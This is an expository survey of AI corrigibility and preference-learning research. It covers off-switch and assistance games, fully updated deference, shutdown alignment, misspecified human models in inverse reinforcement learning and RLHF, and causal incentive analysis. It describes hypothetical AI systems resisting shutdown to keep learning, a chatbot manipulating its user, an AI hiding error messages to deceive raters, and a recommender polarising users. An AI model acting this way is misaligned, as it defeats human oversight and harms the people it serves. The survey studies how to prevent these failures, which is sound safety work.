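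The Bayes-optimal robot is not robust in this way, because β determines how much weight it gives the orders relative to its prior. Suppose a robot can go left or right, and the human's preferred direction is worth 1 and the other −1. The robot starts out 80 per cent sure that the human prefers right, but the human orders it to go left. If the robot assumes that β is 1, the probability it assigns to the human preferring left rises from 20 to 65 per cent, and it obeys. If it assumes that β is 2, that probability rises only to 40 per cent, and it goes right. A maximum-likelihood robot goes left in both cases. The Bayes-optimal robot is therefore more sensitive to a wrong β, even though it is optimal when its model is correct. This result covers only the amount of noise in the orders, not systematic bias.

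### A test for missing features

Milli and colleagues also prove that the maximum-likelihood robot follows a first order whenever any other robot that infers θ would. If its features are right, it should therefore agree with nearly every first order. They use this to test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, estimates θ from each one alone, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. If it disagrees with clearly more than none of them, it probably lacks features, and it obeys from then on. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

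The test's sensitivity depends on the number of features and actions. With one feature and ten actions, a robot can explain only two of the ten possible orders, those for the actions that score highest and lowest on that feature, so it will usually fail at once. With nine features and ten actions, every action is best for some set of weights, barring coincidences. A robot that lacks one of the ten features can therefore explain every order and pass.

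Carey's more general objection is that a check catches only the kinds of error it was designed to catch. Suppose the human repeatedly chooses between a better action and a worse one, and the robot's model of the world treats the two as a single action. The robot then predicts every choice correctly and passes the check. Once it takes over, it always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders forever, and its model will not represent this as disobedience.

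Carey would prefer a small shutdown module with code simple enough to verify. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it, even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within the assistance game framework, but does not construct one.

### Fully updated deference

These failures all start with a programmer's mistake. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that uncertainty about θ would not keep an AI correctable even if the code worked as intended.

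The article begins with the case for deference. An AI believes that one of three utility functions is correct and that the humans will act on the correct one. Any compromise between the three scores poorly on each. If the compromise would achieve 40 per cent of what is possible and the humans would achieve 60 per cent on their own, the AI should let them shut it down, even though it is more capable than they are.

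But the AI can also stay on, watch the humans until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that function itself. If this would achieve nearly 100 per cent, it is better than shutting down. Once the AI has learned everything its model allows, it has no further reason to defer. Even before then, an AI that expects to be able to learn more later has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives a small formal example, an off-switch game with 100 rounds and two possible actions. The robot proposes one action, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot infers that this action is bad, but with 99 rounds left it might discover that the other is good. So it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the other action in the next. The essay restores deference by letting the human also answer "wait". The robot can then take "switch off" to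 mean that neither action is worth doing, provided its model allows for that possibility.

Designers might try to keep the AI from ever resolving its uncertainty. According to *Problem of fully updated deference*, the AI would then average over the remaining possibilities and behave as if the average were a fixed utility function.

How bad this is depends on whether the AI's hypothesis class includes the true reward function. If one of the three functions is right and the AI has correctly identified it, shutting the AI down would be a mistake by the humans' own standards. If all three are wrong, the AI will treat the humans' attempts to stop it as evidence about which of the three they want. It gives zero prior probability to all three being wrong, so no amount of protest can convince it that they are. The objection therefore depends mostly on misspecification.

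### Whether a very broad prior would help

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference (2022)* imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI asks people what that colour is, learns that it is red, then kills them and makes red paperclips. In an exchange with Yudkowsky that appears in the essay, Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replies that an AI could reach such a state only if its prior gave every other goal a probability of zero. In his proposal, the AI starts from a weak prior and converges gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime.

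Carey's game can test this reply. Suppose the faulty robot gives the correct sign some probability instead of none. A human would deliberately order a shutdown on the risky path only if the sign is correct and θ is 1, so a single order is strong evidence for that combination. If the human picks at random one time in a hundred, the robot will shut down if it initially gave the correct sign a probability above about 0.4 per cent. A broad prior works very well here, even though the correct hypothesis starts with little weight.

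It works because somebody anticipated the sign error. Carey writes that to cover errors nobody anticipated, the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, which would also need to be free of serious errors. Recent theory covers far fewer possibilities. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, for example, uses a finite list of possible preferences.

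Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops exploring when it expects to gain more by acting on what it knows than by gathering more evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximizes a weighted average of the utility functions that remain. Yudkowsky expects this average to be far from human values for any prior that people currently know how to write down. A broad prior does not solve this by itself, because it still has to give each hypothesis some weight, and those weights determine the outcome wherever the evidence cannot.

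Russell adds that a prior may leave out the true utility function and still contain a good substitute. If maximizing the substitute gave people 99.9 per cent of the utility they could have had, they would probably be far better off than through their own efforts. That is true, but he defines a good substitute by its results, which nobody can observe in advance. A function might match a person's preferences in every choice ever recorded and yet leave out breathable air, because air was never at stake. An AI that maximized this function could leave the person without air, and so with none of the utility they could have had.

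Russell points out that when an AI stays switched on to learn, "do nothing, keep observing" is itself an action, so the AI should announce it and let the human object unless it is certain to be harmless. The off-switch theorem supports this for an AI that expects the human's answer to be informative. But an AI whose model leaves out the human's actual reason for objecting would treat the objection as a mistake, as Carey's robot does.

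Yudkowsky concedes that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, so looking for one is progress towards an AI that nobody needs to correct. But he objects that if the rule were slightly wrong, the resulting AI still wouldn't let anyone edit it. The argument about priors doesn't answer this objection, because a broader prior makes an uncorrectable error less likely but doesn't make it correctable.

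### People without a settled θ

Even the broadest prior helps only if a true θ exists. Armstrong questions the premise that the human knows the true θ. People have many partial pictures of the world, with clear preferences within each, and what they say they want is usually a simplified version of whichever picture they have in mind. On this view, a true θ would come from some process that combines these preferences, and nobody has carried out that process.

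Armstrong illustrates the difference with an AI that asks someone what they want. The person says they want money and, when the AI checks, says they are sure. An AI that assumes people know their θ has no reason to ask again, so it starts maximizing money. An AI that assumes they have only partial preferences would also ask about cases where money no longer brings what it usually does, such as being rich in a world where there is nothing to buy and nobody likes you. It might still combine the answers badly. Armstrong considers the usual assumption harmless in many situations but disastrous in extreme ones.

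Asking about unsettled preferences may change them. Neth mentions that this complicates the argument that information is always worth having, since a robot's proposal might alter what the human prefers, and the robot could gain by making those preferences easier to satisfy. *The Specification Trap* adds that a reward function inferred from behaviour in today's environment may stop applying once the AI has changed that environment. The standard assistance game rules out both possibilities because θ is fixed before the first move.

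### When a robot provably respects shutdown

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out conditions under which an assistance-game robot shuts down when it should. In their model, the robot first makes a decision that may influence the human. The human then either asks for shutdown or doesn't, and the robot decides whether to shut down. They call a robot shutdown aligned if it is certain to shut down whenever, given what the human has observed, the human would be better off that way. They prove that a robot maximizing the human's expected utility is shutdown aligned if four conditions hold:

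- the robot knows the human's values from its observations by the time it makes the second decision;
- that decision determines whether shutdown happens;
- the human never asks for shutdown when carrying on would be better;
- the robot knows everything that the human has observed.

A robot that knows the human's values and observations can work out whether the human would ask for shutdown. The human asks only when shutting down is better, so the robot chooses to shut down when asked. Because the robot's decision takes effect, the shutdown happens.

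The condition about values is stronger than realizability. It describes a robot that has finished learning and has learned the correct values, which is the favourable case of fully updated deference.

A shutdown-aligned system can still disobey its user. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It still shuts down exactly when it should, because it has worked out what the user really wants. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's policy would be worth −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

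Carey and Everitt add further conditions for a shutdown-aligned robot to follow the human's actual requests. The robot must not shut down indiscriminately, and its decision must again determine whether shutdown happens. The human must be able to shut it down without expected harm, which excludes a robot that has made itself indispensable. Finally, whenever the human asks for shutdown, or fails to ask when they should, the robot must think it possible that shutdown is the better option. Carey and Everitt write that these assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

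They also give an example in which the robot fails despite a grain of truth, meaning that its hypothesis class contains the true model. A human wants one of three things, and the robot can manipulate the human before hearing which. In one model of the human, manipulation shifts the answer by one place, so that someone who wants the first thing asks for the second. In the other, the answer stays accurate. The robot manipulates the human in either case and interprets the answer according to the model it considers more probable. Its expected utility is slightly above 2/3 if that model is right and −2/3 if it is wrong. A robot that left the human alone and did as it was told would get 2/3 under either model.

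Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes any given reward under three constraints. The robot must obey shutdown requests, it must ensure that the human asks for shutdown whenever it is needed, and shutting it down must not be harmful in expectation. If any policy satisfies all three, the algorithm finds one that does. But the second and third constraints depend on the human's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had that function could simply have the robot maximize it. They suggest approximations that need less knowledge of human values, such as favouring actions with small or reversible effects, but leave open whether these are close enough.

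Other recent proposals don't rely on the robot's learning θ. *Corrigibility Transformation (2025)* objects that the off-switch result presupposes an AI that already tries to maximize a human's utility, and building one is a difficult open problem. Its method modifies whatever goal the AI has so that the AI shuts down when someone presses the button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. *The Oversight Game (2025)* leaves preferences aside and studies when an AI should act alone and when it should call on a human overseer with limited capacity.

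## Learning preferences with a wrong model of human behaviour

A robot that infers a reward function from a person's behaviour needs a model of how the person chooses actions. If that model is wrong, the robot may fail to find the true reward function even when its hypothesis class contains it. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three human models that most work on IRL uses. In the formulas below, Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s.

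- Optimality: π(a | s) is above zero only if no other action in that state has a higher Q*.
- Boltzmann rationality: π(a | s) is proportional to exp(β · Q*(s, a)), so better actions are more likely. A larger β means fewer mistakes, the reverse of β in Milli and colleagues' formula.
- Maximum causal entropy: π maximizes E[Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α · H(π(sₜ)))], where H is the entropy, a measure of how random the choice is at each step, and α is the weight on it.

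Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy can predict different choices. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single prize worth 1, and another leads to a room with three prizes worth 0.9 each, and the person may take only one prize. With β = 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational person picks the first door 52 per cent of the time, since it leads to the best prize. With α = 1, a person who maximizes causal entropy picks the second door 73 per cent of the time, because three prizes leave more room for randomness. A robot that saw people favour the second door would therefore infer different preferences depending on which model it assumed.

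### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a robot cannot learn the human model from behaviour alone, because behaviour does not separate what people want from how well they pursue it. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the policy p(R).

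Suppose Ann always chooses tea over coffee. Her choices fit a reward of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, paired with a planner that picks the option with the highest reward. They also fit a reward of −1 for tea and 0 for coffee, paired with a planner that picks the option with the lowest reward. An assistant that believed the second pair would bring Ann coffee.

Watching Ann in more situations would not help. For every planner p there is a planner −p that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R in every environment. More generally, for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is a failure of identifiability, as with the parcel on the faulty scale.

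Preferring the simplest explanation does not reveal what Ann wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Two minus signs barely lengthen a program, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R). An even simpler explanation is that Ann wants nothing and follows a fixed list of habits, because the program then contains only her policy.

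The true pair is probably more complex, since it also has to describe Ann's biases exactly. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of this bias would have to give its size and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This extra complexity is a conjecture, but the appeal to simplicity fails without it because of the minus signs, at least in any programming language that can express negation briefly.

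People nevertheless agree fairly often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about wants and rationality that do not come from observation alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. Each of the three standard human models is a very strong normative assumption because it fixes the whole planner apart from a parameter or two. This makes inference possible, but the planner may be wrong.

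### How much error a human model tolerates

Skalse and Abate give a general framework for studying the effects of a wrong model of human behaviour. A person with the true reward function R* behaves according to a human model g, so the learner observes the policy g(R*). The learner, however, assumes a different model f. With unlimited data, it settles on some reward function R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). The model f is robust to g if every such R_H is close enough to R*.

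Their 2023 paper used two standards of closeness. The weaker requires R_H and R* to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

The optimality model tolerates no misspecification by either standard. By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates any pattern of mistakes, provided the person takes every action with nonzero probability and the best actions most often. By the stricter standard, it tolerates only a wrong β, and the maximum-entropy model tolerates only a wrong α. None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to.

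These standards are all-or-nothing, so a tiny error counts as a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced them with a distance called STARC. It removes from each reward function whatever does not affect the ranking of policies, scales what is left to a standard size and compares the results. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when their rankings are opposite. The model f is ε-robust to g if R_H is always within ε of R* and some technical conditions hold.

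Their theorem about discount factors uses potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. Along any path, these terms cancel except at the start, so they do not affect which policy is better.

Let f_γ be a human model that gives the same policy for any two reward functions that differ by potential shaping with discount factor γ. If γ₁ ≠ γ₂, then f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_γ₂ for any ε < 0.5. This holds for any discount factor in the STARC distance and any environment where the choice of action makes a difference in at least one state.

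All three standard models satisfy the condition, however close the two discount factors are. For example, a person with a discount factor of 0.90 is offered a deal with a reward of 1 now and nothing later, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91. A reward function that gives −9,099 now and +10,000 a step later fits the person's behaviour perfectly, since −9,099 + 0.91 × 10,000 = 1. With the person's real discount factor, the same reward function makes the deal worth −99, so a robot that used it on the person's behalf would turn the deal down. The error in the discount factor is only 0.01, but the reward function multiplies it by 10,000, and the person's behaviour puts no limit on how large that multiplier can be.

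Skalse and Abate prove a similar theorem for errors about the effects of actions. They also show that no continuous human model, which includes the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, is robust to small changes in the observed policy. Some of these failures hardly matter. With β = 1, a person who values left over right by 0.001 goes left 50.025 per cent of the time, and a person with the opposite preference does so 49.975 per cent of the time. A learner could easily confuse the two and get the ranking backwards, but the mistake would leave the person barely worse off. The STARC distance does not reflect how small the loss is, because it rescales both reward functions.

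Other failures are more serious. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses between a safe action and a harmful one, and takes the harmful one once in a billion times. The harmful action is then about 20.7 units of utility worse. A learner that estimates the probability of the harmful choice at one in a thousand concludes that the action is only 6.9 units worse. The two probabilities differ by only about 0.001, but a robot that could gain 1 unit by accepting a 10 per cent risk of the harm would refuse if it used the correct figure and accept if it used the wrong one.

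### A bound that is linear in the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They also begin with a negative result, for a robot that estimates θ by maximum likelihood. If actions are continuous, then for any data set, a person's policy can be arbitrarily close to the robot's model in every state while the robot's estimate of θ is badly wrong. The proof constructs such a person by changing the policy at exactly the actions in the data set, which is unlikely to happen in practice.

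Their main theorem excludes such cases. Write π* for the person's real policy, π̃ for the robot's model of it, θ* for the true parameter and θ̃ for the robot's estimate. Then

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π*(· | s; θ*) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ*))]

The left side is the squared error in θ, averaged over data sets. The right side, which bounds this error, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, averaged over the states the person visits.

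The theorem assumes that the data determine θ uniquely and that both policies are strongly log-concave in θ. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again.

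For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and real discount factors. The bound goes to zero as the two get closer, but it can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it is about 11. A model that gave all five actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

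The experiments gave much better results than this. In three gridworlds, which are small maps of squares, the unknown θ was the reward for reaching a goal. Moves went in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time, and the simulated people either underestimated this risk or gave too little weight to the future. In three versions of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, θ was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated pilots misjudged their engines or were still learning. In all of these, the error in θ was small when the divergence between the policies was small.

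Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the robot's model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in θ fell. These results are encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number in every experiment.

### What separates the two results

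The theorems are compatible because they allow different sets of reward functions. Potential shaping changes the reward function without changing behaviour, so the probability of the data stays constant in that direction, which strong log-concavity rules out. In the example of the deal, suppose the robot knew that the only reward comes one step later and had to infer just its size. If it assumed a discount factor of 0.91 instead of the true 0.90, its estimate would be about 1 per cent too low, and the error would shrink as the assumed factor approached the true one.

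Restricting the class of reward functions brings back the realizability assumption, because the smaller class must still contain the true reward function. Skalse and Abate mention this restriction as a possible way round their theorems, but warn that it is not straightforward for this reason. Strong log-concavity is also a very demanding assumption, since taken literally it fails if there is even one state where the person's choice does not depend on θ. Hong and colleagues give a navigation example that violates it, though they believe many natural biases satisfy it.

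The papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between parameters, and Skalse and Abate object that this can be tiny for two reward functions that rank policies in opposite orders. The linear bound also concerns an average data set from one person, while ε-robustness has to hold for every true reward function in the class, however odd. A designer who knows that only a few reward functions are plausible can reasonably rely on something like the linear bound. But nobody knows of a small class that is sure to contain the right function for a robot that has to learn human values in general.

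### Options the person never considered

A model of human behaviour also includes an assumption about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop that sells an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull packet with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

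Freedman and colleagues simulated people showing a robot a path through a gridworld with lava. The robot treated the person as Boltzmann-rational but was wrong about which paths the person could have shown. The table gives the robot's regret relative to one that knew the real options, averaged over 24 cases for each kind of error.

| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
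|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some real ones and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and more | No | 0.228 |
| Some real ones and some others | No | 2.059 |

Negative regret means the error happened to help. The median was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes did no harm. A few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7, pulled up the mean in the last row. In one of them, the person had only two poor paths and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the person could have taken other paths, all shorter and with less lava, so it inferred that the person preferred lava and longer paths.

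Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. This makes the worst kind of error less likely but is not always safe. The peanut robot, which assumed too many options, falls in the fourth row.

### When the person looks irrational under every hypothesis

A robot can sometimes detect that its hypotheses are inadequate. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate β from each input instead of fixing it in advance. The estimate is high when some θ explains the input well, and the robot then learns from the input. If the person looks irrational under every θ, the estimate is low and the robot's beliefs hardly change.

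In their example, a robot arm carries a coffee mug and can learn only how close to the table the person wants the mug. If the person pushes the arm down towards the table, the robot learns the right value. But if the person turns the mug upright, a robot with a fixed β treats this as information about the preferred distance from the table, learns a preference the person does not have and starts to oscillate. A robot that estimates β mostly ignores this correction. This does less harm, although Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot still does not learn to keep the mug upright.

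The robot cannot tell from a low estimate of β whether the person made a mistake or wants something the robot cannot represent, so its response to a low estimate matters a great deal. Learning nothing from the push is sensible for the mug, but if Carey's faulty robot learned nothing from an order to shut down, it would continue along the risky path. Milli and colleagues' robot, which obeys when its features seem inadequate, is safer in that situation.

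### The human model in preference training

Many AI companies train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and a reward model learns from their choices. This usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann rationality with two options:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (G(A) − G(B))))

Here G is the return, the total reward of an output or of a whole sequence of actions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training the reward model amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. The book describes Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a complex process, useful mainly because it gives a simple loss. If Bradley–Terry is correct and the raters see everything, unlimited comparisons determine G up to an added constant, and therefore the best policy.

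*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when raters see only part of what the AI did. In one example, an AI installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the rater reads. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5, hiding the error lowers this to −6, and skipping the installation is worth 0. If a rater sees an empty log and thinks a skipped installation and a hidden failure are equally likely, they value the log at −3. This is better than the −5 they give when the error is visible, so training teaches the AI to hide errors.

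The paper proves that whenever this kind of training produces a suboptimal policy, that policy has at least one of two faults. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. One fault is deceptive inflation, where the AI makes raters overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy, and so looks better than that policy. The other is overjustification, where the AI gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating it, for instance by filling the log with details that nobody wants.

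Training could take the raters' beliefs into account if designers knew them. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater in four cases. Training with the correct beliefs found the best policy in three, one of which they attributed to luck, while standard training found it in none. Even a perfect model of the rater can leave the reward ambiguous. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, so the rater's comparisons determine only the average value of the two. An AI could then learn that suppressing messages is extremely valuable, and no comparison would contradict it. When there is no such ambiguity, small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. Lang and colleagues assume throughout that raters are Boltzmann-rational given their beliefs. They consider this assumption false in practice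 but optimistic, since real raters are likely to cause problems at least as bad.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the beliefs easier to specify. A rater no longer needs a probability for every possible course of events, only an impression of how strongly certain features are present, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. The designers do not need to know those features exactly, as long as their own model can represent every return function and pattern of feedback that the true model allows. The theory still assumes that the return is a weighted sum of features, and Lang and Forré have not yet tested their proposal for building such a model from large AI systems.

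Other recent papers change the formula used to predict people's choices or limit how wrong it can be. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites evidence from 2022 that when people compare short clips of behaviour, differences in regret predict their choices better than differences in total reward. The usual formula uses total reward, so it can lead to the wrong conclusion when a rater prefers a good decision in a bad position to a blunder in a good one. The paper therefore uses comparisons of complete runs instead of clips, although its raters are simulated.

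*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows several sources of feedback to deviate from the true reward, provided that their total deviation stays within a budget. Its upper bound on regret grows with the budget at the same rate as the lower bound. Raters who all shared a blind spot would presumably add to the total deviation with every comparison, so the result is better suited to occasional errors than to systematic ones. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the plain Boltzmann model, applying it to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, with a reward that is linear in known features.

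### Testing the human model on people

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* instead prescribes a learning algorithm for the human to follow, and the assistant sees the reward after every round. Over many rounds, the pair earns at least about 63 per cent of what the best pair of fixed policies would have earned. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. The 63 per cent guarantee does not cover people who behave as they normally would.

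*AssistanceZero* chooses its model of human behaviour by experiment and does not try to change how people behave. An assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the player has in mind. A neural network predicts the design and the player's next actions, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan.

The researchers compared eight human models with recordings of five people. The two models that only maximized reward, one of them close to Boltzmann rationality, predicted people's actions badly and built much too fast. After ten minutes they had finished at least 99 per cent of the house, while the real players had finished 80 per cent. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, finishing at most 41 per cent. The model with the best balance combined imitation with planning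 and finished 75 per cent.

With this model as the player, the assistant built about a quarter of each house, and the player needed 179 actions instead of 245. It also worked with real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an AI that had only learned to imitate one.

*AssistanceZero* still assumes a fixed human model, a reward that counts correctly placed blocks, and designs that resemble those in its training data. It avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because the researchers gave each player a design, displayed on the screen as a transparent blueprint. They therefore knew the goal behind every recorded action and could learn the planner directly. This method isn't available when the goal is unknown, as it is for what people want from life.

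## Causal diagrams and what they prove about an agent's incentives

Causal incentive analysis starts from the objective that designers have given an agent, so it does not require anyone to infer what a person wants. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard version of the theory. To apply it, an analyst needs a correct diagram of which variables affect which, but no numbers.

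Such diagrams are now common in AI safety theory. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists uses from analysing reward tampering, where an AI system changes its own reward function, to defining honesty, deception and manipulation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

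### Diagrams with decisions and utilities

A structural causal model gives every variable a function that computes its value from its parents (the variables that directly affect it) and a random noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another and stand for whatever the model leaves out. No variable may affect itself, even indirectly, so once the noise terms have values, the functions determine everything else. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. For example, air pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the chance of rain. Moving the needle by hand fixes the reading but does not change the chance of rain.

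A causal influence diagram shows the arrows from parents to children and has three kinds of node:

- a decision node, which the agent controls;
- one or more utility nodes, whose sum the agent tries to maximize and which have no outgoing arrows;
- structure nodes, for everything else that matters.

An arrow from a variable into the decision node is an information link, and it means that the agent observes that variable before it decides. No function determines the decision node's value until the agent chooses a policy. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility. The theorems below cover diagrams with a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a policy for many steps.

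Adding functions for all the other nodes and probabilities for the noise terms gives a full numerical model. Many such models are compatible with the same diagram, since an arrow permits an effect without requiring one. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one compatible model has it. A negative test result therefore proves that no compatible model has the incentive, while a positive result means only that the incentive is possible.

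### A recommender that changes opinions

Everitt and colleagues' main safety example is an algorithm that chooses a series of posts to show a user and tries to maximize clicks. Its designers want it to suit the user's interests, but not to make the user more predictable by showing polarising content. The diagram has these arrows:

- the user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, which the recommender observes;
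- the original opinions and the posts affect the user's later, influenced opinions;
- the posts and the influenced opinions affect clicks, which are the utility.

Suppose the recommender chooses between a balanced feed and a polarising one. All users start out moderate. The balanced feed leaves them moderate and the polarising feed makes them extreme. The table gives illustrative numbers of clicks per hundred posts.

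| | Moderate user | Extreme user |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced feed | 10 | 4 |
| Polarising feed | 6 | 15 |

Moderate users dislike the polarising feed, but it turns them into people who like it. The balanced feed earns 10 and the polarising feed earns 15, so the optimal policy is to polarise.

### Four incentives and their tests

**Value of information.** A variable X has value of information if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by observing X than by not observing it. This applies only to variables that the decision does not affect. To test for it, an analyst adds an information link from X to the decision and checks whether X could still provide information about a utility that the decision affects, given the decision and the agent's other observations.

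The check uses a rule called d-separation. Information can travel along a path of arrows in either direction, but a known variable blocks a path that runs through it, as B does in A → B → C or A ← B → C. The exception is a variable where two arrows meet, as in A → B ← C. That path is open only if B, or something B affects, is known. For example, burglars and earthquakes can both set off an alarm. The two are unrelated until someone hears the alarm, but then learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

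An agent loses no utility if it ignores an observation that fails this test. Deleting the information links from all such observations gives a reduced diagram, which two of the other tests use.

A variable X has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change the decision. A diagram admits a response incentive on X exactly when the reduced diagram has a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from X to the decision. Designers want an AI system to respond to its shutdown button, but they don't want a system that screens applicants to respond to their race.

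A variable X has **value of control** if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by choosing the function that determines X as well as its own policy. A diagram admits value of control for X exactly when the reduced diagram has a directed path from X to a utility node.

**Instrumental control incentive.** This incentive concerns variables that the agent can actually influence. Let X_d be the value X would have if the decision were d. Let U(X_d) be the total utility if X took that value while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some observations o and some d, every optimal policy gives

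E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

*Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) explains this using two imagined copies of the decision. One affects the world only through X, and the other in every other way. The incentive exists if the copy that works through X makes a difference to utility. In the recommender example, the polarising feed earns 15, but it would earn only 6 if shown to a user with the opinions a balanced feed would have produced. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions.

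A diagram admits this incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that the same graphical test applies to a formal definition of what an agent intends to bring about.

The four tests give the following results for the recommender's diagram.

| | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
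|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model of original opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influenced opinions | Not defined | No | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" may not hold for particular numbers. With the click rates above, observing the original opinions has no value because everyone starts out moderate. Controlling the influenced opinions adds no value either, because the polarising feed already produces the best combination in the table.

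### Why no path means no incentive

The negative half of the instrumental control test has a short proof. Suppose no directed path runs from the decision D through X to a utility node. Then either no directed path leads from D to X, or none leads from X to any utility node, because otherwise the two paths would join at X to form such a path.

Suppose the policy and the values of all the noise terms are fixed. If no path leads from D to X, the decision does not affect X, so X_d equals X and setting X to X_d changes nothing. If no path leads from X to a utility node, setting X to any value leaves utility the same. In both cases, U(X_d) = U. Since this holds for every policy and all values of the noise terms, expected utility is also unchanged, and there is no incentive on X.

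For the other half, Everitt and colleagues take a diagram that has such a path and construct a model with the incentive. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The utility then equals the decision, whose value reaches the utility through X.

The proof of the negative half uses only the arrows, so it holds however strongly posts affect opinions and however many people click. It also doesn't require the noise terms to be independent, so it still holds when two variables have a hidden common cause. The test for value of information no longer holds in that case, because the hidden cause could carry information that the diagram does not show.

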